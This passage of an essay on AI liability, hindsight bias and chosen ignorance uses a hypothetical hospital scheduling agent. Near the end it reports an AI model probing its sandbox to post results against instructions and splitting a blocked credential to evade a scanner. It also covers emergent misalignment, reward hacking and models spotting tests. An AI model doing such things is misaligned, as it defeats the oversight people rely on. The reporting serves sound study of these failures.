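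Negligence can also make firms spend too much on information. Shavell and Louis Kaplow showed this for a rule that judges every firm as if it had investigated, whether or not investigating was worthwhile. A firm that learns of a danger and takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains. Suppose the test of the scheduling agent costs 7 and the fix only halves the harm. Testing and fixing then cost society 7 + 0.1 × (4 + 50) = 12.4, which is more than the 10 it would lose without them. But the developer pays only 7.4, and it will test if courts would otherwise charge it for the full harm. (It will not test if they charge it only for the half that the fix would have prevented.)

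These results suggest a way to decide when a claim of surprise should succeed. The lawyer and economist Guido Calabresi argued in 1975, much as Esper and Keating do, that liability cannot deter an injury that the injurer thought had no chance of happening. Ben-Shahar's chapter answers that a firm may know an activity produces many surprises without being able to name them, and liability will then lead it to do less of that activity. The chapter adds that liability also affects how hard the firm looks for risks. It therefore proposes replacing unforeseeability with "expensive foreseeability", which would excuse only risks that were too costly to anticipate. In the original example, a test would be worth running at any cost up to 9.6, so the developer's claim of surprise should fail unless the test would have cost more than that. A court would need some idea of the odds and costs as they looked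 beforehand, but experts can estimate these.

### Liability by hindsight

Some courts have gone further and judged a product's design by what people learned from using it, even if no scientist could have known this when the manufacturer made it. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1998) examined how this practice affects manufacturers' incentives, with asbestos litigation as a prominent example. The manufacturer it considers has to design and sell a product while uncertain whether it is harmful.

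In the scheduling example, a court using hindsight would hold the developer liable whenever the hazard emerged, because anyone who knows about the hazard would clearly find it reasonable to spend 4 to prevent 100 in harm. Not testing would cost the developer 10, so it would test. Victims would not have to prove what a search would have found, which removes the largest obstacle to a high q.

The rule works less well if no test could have found the hazard. The developer then pays an expected 10 whatever it does, and learns nothing. It might raise its price or withdraw the agent, which would be a loss if the agent saves more patients than it harms. A rule based on hindsight is therefore most useful when a court suspects that a cheap test existed but the plaintiff cannot prove it.

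These calculations all assume that the developer decides before anyone is hurt. In a 2005 article on product recalls, Ben-Shahar argued that liability weakens manufacturers' incentive to learn more about products already in use. He opened the article with a newspaper report about the flood of lawsuits expected over the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

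Suppose the scheduling agent's hazard, if it exists, has already caused 100 in harm that nobody has traced to the agent, and will cause another 100 unless the developer fixes it. A test would also expose the past harm, so testing costs 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 100) = 12.4. Not testing costs 20q, so the developer tests only if q exceeds 0.62, compared with 0.24 for a new product. AI developers face this version of the choice all the time because they keep updating systems that customers already use.

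### Research that nobody did

Manufacturers of potentially toxic products have an even stronger reason not to investigate, according to the law professor Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Her argument concerns latent harms, such as a cancer that appears decades after exposure, for which plaintiffs must produce scientific research linking the product to the illness. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, and plaintiffs and governments are unlikely to do it. A manufacturer that does none can generally avoid liability. Doing the research may give plaintiffs the evidence they lack, so in the example, running the test raises q. Even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect the manufacturer from liability.

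Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million at human doses, researchers would need to study about six million rodents, half of them unexposed, for 18 to 24 months. A manufacturer has a good excuse for being surprised if it could not run such an experiment, but not if it skipped an ordinary study. Wagner found that courts left the plaintiff to fill both kinds of gap. An AI developer will find it harder to argue that testing would have taken too many trials, because simulating a million patients costs far less than running a study on a million mice. It would have a better excuse if the simulated patients did not resemble the real ones.

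Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce, and Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important ones. Her theory predicts these gaps, but they don't prove that liability caused them. Companies may also avoid safety research because it costs money and rivals who sell the same chemical benefit from it for free. Wagner herself also blames failures of markets and regulation. A better test would compare companies' research on latent harms with their research on immediate ones, since her argument largely stops applying when victims can easily see what hurt them.

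The same limit matters for AI. If a heart patient dies during an eight-day delay, the hospital has a record of it and the family has questions. If the agent delayed thousands of patients by a day each and slightly worsened their chances, probably no family would notice, and only a study of the whole group could reveal the harm. The developer would have most of the data for that study but little legal reason to do it.

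Wagner later extended the argument beyond lawsuits. She wrote in 2004 that regulators may impose further requirements on a company that assesses its own harms, and that companies also pay to discredit public research when the stakes are high. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposes that tort law should make corporations rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. Ariel Porat and Alex Stein had proposed a related remedy in 1997. Whoever created uncertainty about the cause of an injury, or could best have prevented that uncertainty, would be liable for it. Either proposal would raise the cost of not testing without requiring victims to show what the tests would have found.

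### Punitive damages and insurance

Punitive damages depend on what the defendant knew, so they can discourage developers from testing for hazards. A developer that finds a hazard can avoid these damages by fixing it, but the fix may fail. Suppose a test costs 2 and has a 10% chance of finding a hazard, which costs 4 to fix. If the fix fails one time in five, and a jury that reads the test report then awards 300 in punitive damages on top of 100 in compensation, a developer that tests expects to pay 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.2 × 400) = 10.4. This is slightly more than the 10 it would expect to pay without testing if it were liable for all harm. Without punitive damages, a developer that tests would expect to pay only 4.4.

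A jury that punished a sincere attempt at repair would be misapplying the law, since trying to fix a hazard is not conscious disregard of it. How much the prospect of such punishment discourages testing therefore depends on how often a company's lawyers expect juries to make that mistake. Courts can also use punitive damages to encourage testing, by treating a deliberate refusal to look as conscious disregard. If q is 0.2, a developer expects to pay only 2 without testing, so it does not test. Raising the total award from 100 to above 120 would make testing the cheaper choice.

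Insurance can give a developer a reason not to test for a hazard, even if the test is free. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a firm that dislikes risk can buy full cover at a price equal to its expected costs. Suppose the scheduling agent's hazard has no fix. An untested developer pays a premium of 10. If it tests, it has a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 10 per cent chance of paying 100. The average premium is still 10, but the developer would rather not know the result because testing replaces a certain cost with a gamble, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call classification risk. A cheap fix would usually make the test worthwhile again. An insurer could also remove the gamble by charging everyone the same premium and refunding the extra cost of precautions to customers who take them after learning that they are dangerous.

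Insurance policies add another reason to avoid certain kinds of knowledge. The standard US general liability policy excludes injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Courts generally require more than foreseeability before they apply this exclusion, since a policy that excluded every foreseeable injury would cover almost no negligence. An internal estimate that the agent will misplace one urgent patient a month might therefore endanger the developer's coverage, though a vague worry about the agent would not. Insurers may also ask applicants about known problems, and a developer that never looked for any can truthfully say it knows of none.

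A developer facing a claim thus has a second reason to call the harm a surprise. Even if the court finds the harm foreseeable, the developer wants its insurer to accept that the developer did not expect it.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks regardless of what the customer knew about them. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted broader ones. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model implies that this could encourage testing, because uninsured firms that dislike risk gain from learning about it under several of the liability rules. But this incentive depends on the firm having enough money to lose. A developer with assets of 20 can lose only 20 however much harm it causes, so it expects to lose 2 and will not spend 2.4 to avoid the harm. The problem is worst for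 catastrophic harms, which no company could pay for.

### What companies tell investors

Securities law gives companies a reason to name risks in advance. US companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks of the investment, and a company that warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if the danger materialises and the share price falls. A company making its first sale of shares to the public, called an initial public offering (IPO), can be liable for a material misstatement in its registration document even if the mistake was innocent.

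Investors can also sue a company for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had warned that security failures might happen when, according to the investors, it had already found one in its Google+ social network. The same court allowed a similar claim against Facebook in 2023 over the misuse of users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

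Companies have therefore been warning investors about AI for years. Microsoft said in its annual report for 2018 that AI algorithms might be flawed and data sets biased, and Alphabet said in its report for the same year that AI products could raise new ethical, technological and legal problems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went much further in the IPO filing it published in October 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In that section, the company warns that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

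A company that has published a long list of risks cannot easily say later that nobody imagined AI could do serious harm. The list counts as a prior warning of any kind of harm it names. However, a warning of existential risk, like a warning that "the agent will make mistakes", does not point to any particular precaution. The length of the list also makes each item less informative, because lawyers have good reason to include dangers that nobody at the company expects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger. If he is right, even a very long section on risks may understate what a company believes.

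Which risks an institution discloses also depends on the audience. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers losses to shareholders in detail but includes little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. If the scheduling agent killed a few patients but did not affect sales, its developer might have nothing material to tell investors.

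Securities law also rewards naming a risk more than investigating it. The scheduling agent's developer can truthfully write that its products "may contain undetected errors" without spending 2 on a test. If the developer runs the test and finds the hazard, the same sentence may become misleading, and the developer must fix the hazard, disclose it or risk a lawsuit. A company that doesn't intend to fix or disclose a hazard is still better off not knowing about it.

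### Reputation, staff and careers

The models treat the firm as a single decision-maker that cares only about money and pays only through the courts. Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, points out that reputation can make a firm careful even without liability. Customers who know that a company's water heaters fail will pay less for them, so the company has a reason to make them more reliable. The developer of a hospital scheduling agent would have the same reason if hospitals told each other about accidents, but not if they kept them confidential. A developer can also use good test results to win customers, and it will find some hazards while trying to make its product work better.

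Competition has the opposite effect. If testing delayed the launch and the developer lost 8 in sales, testing would cost it 10.4 in total, and it would not test even if it were liable for all harm. Much of that 8 would go to a rival, so the delay would cost society less than it cost the developer.

People within a company have their own reasons to want to know about a hazard or not. Engineers who find one and see their managers ignore it may resign or tell a journalist, which makes a known and neglected hazard more damaging to the company. Managers may earn a bonus for this year's launch and work somewhere else by the time anyone is hurt. Directors seldom pay personally, and Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, whom Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to. Laboratory experiments suggest that people choose strategic ignorance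 even when they face no threat of a lawsuit.

The models fit public bodies least well. Taxpayers fund any damages, and legal immunities block many negligence claims against US government agencies, so q may be close to zero however strong the evidence is. The agency's legal costs also matter less to the official deciding on a system than who will have to explain the decision. An official who delays a useful system because of a hazard that turns out not to exist may be blamed at once. If the official approves the system and the hazard is real, the harm may appear years later, and the official can say that nobody warned the agency.

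Choosing to stay ignorant is also harder in practice than in the models. A developer that operates its own system receives complaints, error logs and security alerts whether or not it pays for a test. The manager who reads the ward clerk's unsolicited email has to decide whether to investigate and whether to reply in writing, knowing that a plaintiff's lawyer may one day read the reply.

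## Experiments on hindsight, avoided information and blame

When that lawyer reads the clerk's email aloud in court, everyone in the room knows that the patient died, which the manager did not know when the email arrived. Psychologists have measured how much such knowledge changes people's judgments, and their results are the best experimental support for institutions that say people judge them unfairly. Other experiments are less favourable to institutions. They show that many people decline free information that might oblige them to behave well, and that people sometimes blame a company less when a machine made the mistake.

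### Judging once the outcome is known

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began this research in 1975 with three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the original article, about 370 students read short descriptions of real but obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group, chosen at random, was not told how the event ended. Each of the other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as true, though for three of these groups it was false.

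Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The corresponding figures for a Gurka victory were 21 and 38 per cent. Reading that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons across four events, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The proportional increase was largest for unlikely outcomes, which matters here because claims of surprise usually concern harms that looked improbable.

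In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and overshot by 8.7 points. Jurors in a negligence case have much the same task as the third group.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence about the war said British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. The ward clerk's email could likewise seem more important after a death.

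People's memories of their own predictions are also unreliable. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, for events they believed had happened, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An engineer who testifies that they expected a failure all along may therefore be sincere but wrong, so a dated email is much better evidence than a recollection.

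Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect size of 0.60, meaning that the groups' averages differed by 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure may use the same data, since its summary is nearly identical. Researchers have also found the bias in surgeons reviewing operations and physicians assessing diagnoses, so the evidence for it isn't limited to experiments with stories about the Gurkas. But its size evidently varies, so nobody can correct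 a verdict by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points.

### A flood before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, applied the question to negligence law, using a story based on the Buffalo drawbridge flood. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each listened to a half-hour recording with slides. Twenty-five heard a planning hearing at which a city had to decide whether to pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter. Another 26 heard a trial set after the flood. The city had not hired an operator, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and a flooded bakery was suing. The witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both versions.

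An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so under Learned Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. Everyone heard an instruction in the recordings to apply that threshold. Six of the 25 participants at the hearing (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator, while 15 of the 26 at the trial (58 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

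Both versions included a prior warning. The city's Disaster Preparedness Commission had written a memorandum explaining that ice or debris could get caught under the bridge and cause a flood, and recommending that the city consider a winter operator. One of the commission's civil engineers presented it as a witness, but the commission's chairman dismissed the engineer as overzealous. Three quarters of the people who saw the memorandum before any flood still thought the risk was too small to justify paying for an operator. So even a specific warning that recommends a precaution doesn't prove that ignoring it was unreasonable.

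With groups this small, the true gap between hearing and trial could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 59 percentage points. There is also some doubt about what caused the gap. Participants who held the city liable put the chance of a flood at 18 per cent on average, while those who wanted to hire the operator beforehand put it at 16 per cent. They may have decided who should win first and then picked a number above or below 10 per cent to match. A trial also invites people to assign blame, unlike a planning meeting. The students judged alone, without the deliberation of a real jury, and heard no instructions about the burden of proof.

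No one knows the correct probability, either. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, in which case the hearing group would have made the mistake and the trial group would have corrected it. The experiment shows that the two groups disagree, and that a city that followed the majority of the hearing group would probably lose at trial.

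### When a bad outcome is real evidence

Some apparent hindsight bias is sensible learning from outcomes. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that bad outcomes can indicate bad decisions, and that courts should weigh them as evidence instead of only trying to keep them from jurors. Suppose half of all hospitals supervise their scheduling agents well and have a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal misranking each year, while the other half supervise them badly and have a 1 in 50 chance. If a court knows only that a hospital had a fatal misranking this year, the chance that the hospital supervised its agents badly rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

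Once the court knows exactly how the hospital supervised the agent, it can learn much less from the death. The death is then mainly evidence of how dangerous agents are, and a reasonable manager in March did not have that evidence. Fischhoff accepted that people in his first experiment could properly learn from the outcome. But that cannot excuse the errors in his other two experiments, where the question, as in negligence law, was what someone who did not know the outcome would have thought.

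### Professional judges

Judges showed hindsight bias in an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, which Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises. The 84 German judges, who had between one and eight years of trial experience, read a criminal negligence case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome considered the harm significantly more foreseeable and found negligence more often. The difference in perceived foreseeability accounted for the difference in verdicts.

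The judges also rated how foreseeable it was that some unspecified harm would occur, and knowing the outcome made no significant difference to these ratings. If this held generally, it would favour Abungu's proposal that courts ask about the category of harm instead of the precise failure, because the answer would be less exposed to hindsight. Oeberst and Goeckenjan caution that the question was vague, and that judges who knew the outcome may have had that particular harm in mind while the others had to guess which harm was meant. A fairer test would name the category, such as "the agent will misrank urgent patients".

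In studies of American judges, the effect of hindsight varied with the task. Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found in 2001 that federal magistrate judges who knew how an appeal had ended thought that result more predictable. Ten years later, the same researchers found that knowing what a police search had uncovered made little difference to judges' rulings on whether the police had sufficient grounds for it. Judges have a large body of precedent on searches, which may keep their rulings consistent, but almost none on AI agents.

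### Attempts to remove the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski gave the trial to a third group, of 25 students, with an added instruction from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Fourteen of them (56 per cent) still held the city liable. Earlier experiments reduced the bias more when participants wrote down reasons why something else might have happened, but few courts would ask jurors to do this.

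Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, compared three remedies in ten preregistered online experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses workers near a river that flooded two years ago. The farmer decides against flood barriers this year and refurbishes the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. The table gives the effect of the bad ending on people's judgements, in standard deviations.

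| What participants did or heard first | Probability of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the probability before reading the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both endings, then learned which one happened | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Heard that an expert witness put the chance at 5 per cent | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

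Kneer and Skoczen conclude that the expert worked best. This is clear for probability, but reading both endings did at least as well for negligence and punishment. Their claim that the expert removed the effect on negligence altogether is too strong, because the remaining effect of 0.28 among 169 people could easily be real even though it is not statistically significant.

In the fatal ending, the flood follows a downpour "that nobody saw coming". Participants who read this ending still rated the flood as more foreseeable than did participants who read that the river stayed low. Simply claiming surprise evidently does not cancel the effect of the outcome, but without a version that omitted the phrase, we can't tell whether it made participants judge the farmer a little less harshly.

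To find out whether people regard the effect as a mistake, Kneer and Skoczen showed 84 participants two farmers side by side who differed only in their luck. About four in five gave the two floods practically the same probability, which suggests that most people, when they can compare the cases, think luck should not affect the estimate. But about half would still punish the unlucky farmer more. In separate experiments, Kneer found that the outcome also influenced whether mock jurors called an action reasonable, and argues that this is part of what the word means to them. If so, correcting the jurors' estimate of the probability would not be enough, because the law tells them to decide whether the defendant acted reasonably.

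In the experiment, the 5 per cent figure came from a neutral witness whom nobody contradicted. In an AI lawsuit, each side would hire its own expert, and a new kind of agent may have no record of past failures from which to calculate such a figure. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time. They concede that this fails in famous cases, and it would be hard to find an AI security expert who hasn't heard about the Hugging Face break-in.

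Hindsight bias also changes what institutions do beforehand. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) show with a mathematical model that auditors who expect biased judges will take more care than is worthwhile, and that capping their liability generally doesn't solve the problem. For an AI developer, the bias may instead offset the obstacles that keep victims from winning. In the earlier example, the developer would not run a test because only 19 per cent of victims would succeed, and testing was worthwhile only if more than 24 per cent did. If hindsight bias meant that 60 per cent of families could convince a court instead of 40 per cent, 29 per cent of victims would succeed and the developer would test. This is a poor way to encourage testing, though, because developers who tested carefully and found nothing would face the same biased jurors.

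Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they still have to learn. A company that decides its last accident was obvious may wrongly expect the next one to be obvious too.

### Choosing not to know

The second group of experiments concerns people who could find out about a harm and prefer not to. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the best known, which Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007. One participant, the decider, chooses between two ways of splitting money with a stranger, who has no say. Option A pays the decider $6 and the stranger $1, and option B pays each of them $5. Seventy-four per cent of deciders chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

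In the second version, the decider still gets $6 from A and $5 from B, but does not know what the stranger gets. The stranger's payments are equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they are swapped, A gives the stranger $5 and B gives $1, so A is better for both people. The decider can find out which version applies by clicking a button for free. A decider who cared about the stranger's payment would always click.

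Yet 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those chose A, accepting an even chance that the stranger would get only $1. Of the deciders who clicked and found that A would hurt the stranger, 25 per cent chose it. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The groups were small (19 deciders in the open version and 32 in the hidden one), but Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment that also controlled for other explanations.

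*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) later combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. Forty per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. The tendency to avoid information is therefore well established, at least in the laboratory, although most participants did look at it.

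Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest a more charitable explanation, which is that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain of the harm. Negligence law requires precautions even when the harm is uncertain. But a manager who holds this belief could leave a test undone with a clear conscience and later be surprised that anyone objects.

People also adjust their idea of fairness to suit themselves. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, which Spiekermann describes, one participant could propose splitting $10 equally, splitting it $8 to $2 in the proposer's favour, or tossing a coin to choose between the two splits. Eighty-one per cent of proposers thought the coin toss fair, but only 51 per cent of receivers did. Proposers estimated that 76 per cent of receivers would agree. A developer's staff may similarly overestimate how many outsiders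 would accept their level of testing as reasonable.

Another experiment comes closer to a false claim of surprise, because participants could hide what they had. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 members of the public divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger through a German newspaper's website. Giving €500 looks generous if the total was €1,000. Among people with €3,000, 7.6 per cent gave exactly €500 when the stranger would not learn the total, compared with 2.6 per cent when the stranger would learn it. Some people exploit others' ignorance of the total, but they were a small minority in this experiment.

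These games resemble a company's decisions only loosely. The participants risked a few dollars, or a small chance at a larger sum, and nobody could sue them. They also decided alone. If five engineers could each look at a test result, and each independently had a 40 per cent chance of avoiding it, the chance that none of them looked would be about 1 per cent. Ignorance in a company therefore depends much more on whether the engineers who look tell the people who decide than on whether any one engineer avoids looking. Public inquiries offer better evidence on that than laboratory experiments do.

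### Accidents and preventable failures

Timothy Coombs, who studies crisis communication, developed a theory of which explanations protect an organisation's reputation once a harm is public. It divides crises into three groups by how much responsibility people assign to the organisation. They assign little when the organisation is a victim, for example of a natural disaster or sabotage, somewhat more after an accident, and most when the organisation could have prevented the event. Coombs advises organisations to accept more responsibility as people assign them more. He recommends excuses after an accident, and apology and compensation after a preventable failure.

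The theory places accidents caused by technical error in the middle group and those caused by human error in the preventable group, which is the worst. If the scheduling agent's developer persuades people that the patient died from a technical fault nobody could have anticipated, the death moves out of the worst group. Coombs classes an organisation's claim that it could not control events as an excuse.

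An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Patrick Vyncke tested the theory experimentally in *Restoring Reputations in Times of Crisis* (2010). Their 316 participants each read about one of the three types of crisis, followed by a denial, an excuse or an attempt to make amends. Preventable crises damaged the company's reputation most, as Coombs predicted. But making amends worked best overall, and matching the response to the type of crisis brought no significant benefit. This suggests that a company gains more when people see the event as an accident than when it chooses the response the theory prescribes for accidents.

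Whether to apologise also depends on what people suspect. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues had participants watch a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Depending on the version, the accountant had allegedly either not known the tax rules well enough or broken them on purpose. An apology restored more trust than a denial after the alleged mistake, but a denial restored more after the alleged dishonesty. People can forgive incompetence because a person may correct it, but they take an admission of dishonesty as confirming bad character.

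Claiming surprise is attractive because it denies the worse accusation, that the company knew about the danger and carried on, and concedes at most that the company didn't know enough. But the claim can backfire if contrary evidence comes out later. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave participants later evidence of the accountant's guilt or innocence. When the evidence showed guilt, participants trusted the accountant more if the earlier response had been an apology. A company that knows its files contain a warning, and expects a lawsuit to expose it, therefore has a reason to avoid claiming surprise.

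The participants in these studies had no history with the company or the accountant and nothing to lose by trusting them. They answered within minutes, whereas Hugging Face's customers had data at stake and months to read further disclosures.

### Blaming the machine

People seem to judge companies less harshly when an algorithm caused the harm. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and were less likely to consider the company legally liable, because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. The effect might be smaller for the hospital, because people are unlikely to suspect even a human scheduler of malice toward heart patients.

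In the eight experiments of *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi similarly found that consumers reacted less negatively to a company after an algorithm's error than after a person's. Consumers saw the algorithm as less able to act on its own, and so as less responsible. The difference was smaller when the algorithm used machine learning or had human features. A developer that stresses in its defence how independently its agent learns and acts may therefore lose some of the sympathy that a simple computer error would attract.

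Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) found a seemingly opposite effect of human features. When an AI system seemed to have a more human mind, participants blamed the system more and the company less. The two results are compatible because Joo asked who deserved the blame, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured attitudes towards the brand. A customer can avoid a company without thinking it guilty. Joo's result gives some support to the complaint by Nguyen and colleagues that words like "rogue" distract from corporate responsibility.

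None of these experiments isolates the effect of calling an AI system's behaviour unpredictable. To do that, an experiment would have to describe the same system and the same harm to every participant, and vary only whether the company says it could not have predicted the behaviour. Half of each group could also read an internal warning dated before the harm, to test how much of any benefit from the claim remains. Participants would also need some reason to care about the answer, since people reading a short story about a hospital have not lost anyone or heard two weeks of cross-examination before deciding whom to believe.

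## How well AI failures can be predicted in advance

A claim that an AI failure came as a surprise is easier to believe if such failures are hard to predict. Researchers have started to test this by recording forecasts and comparing them with what happened. Their results depend heavily on what the forecaster has to predict.

### Why a developer might be surprised

In a conventional scheduling program, a programmer writes the rules the program follows. The developer of a language model sets a target, such as solving coding tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour, and very different behaviours can earn the same score. In Rane's example, recognising snow worked as well in training as recognising wolves.

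Tests before release cover only a small part of what users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical safety tests at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Models can also often tell a test from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from standard tests and 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations.

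OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that such tests missed in an internal model the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day before announcing its role in the Hugging Face break-in. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post a task's results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the task's own instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

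OpenAI paused the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. It then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

The report is good evidence that the tests missed these failures, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen them. Earlier models had stayed inside the sandbox partly because they gave up when it blocked them, and OpenAI had built a model that kept trying. An engineer who asked which safeguards depended on the models giving up would have had a reason to test the sandbox again.

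### A result that people failed to predict

A better example of real surprise is an experiment that Owain Evans, who directs the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, and his colleagues published in February 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on examples in which a novice asks for simple code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports that the model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

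They also asked people to predict the result without telling them the experiment had been done. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview, Evans says that the people they asked did not expect the result, and that he knows of no theory that predicted it. Asking people who don't know the outcome avoids hindsight bias. But Evans calls the survey "little", and it covered a single result that the team already knew to be surprising. A survey that included ordinary results would better show how often researchers are wrong.

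Small changes to the training data made a large difference. The malicious answers disappeared when the researchers removed the security flaws, and mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Weaker models showed much less of the effect when trained on the same data, so a developer who tested the data on one first might have seen little wrong. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure the problem almost at once, largely because the responses in the two sets of examples differed in length. Few people checking the data for signs of danger would have thought to compare response lengths.

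Once researchers have published a surprise like this, other developers have a warning. Anthropic later found the same effect in a more realistic setting, where a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Evans also told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic models trained for internal use to answer every request turned out to have some unintended malicious tendencies. A developer that trains a model on bad behaviour today may still not know how else the model will misbehave, but it has good reason to check for more than the behaviour it trained.

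Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether AI can make such predictions from the training data alone. They gave 17 models extra training on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to check for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Before the training, a forecaster had to estimate the chance that a given failure would become clearly more common. Its score is the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

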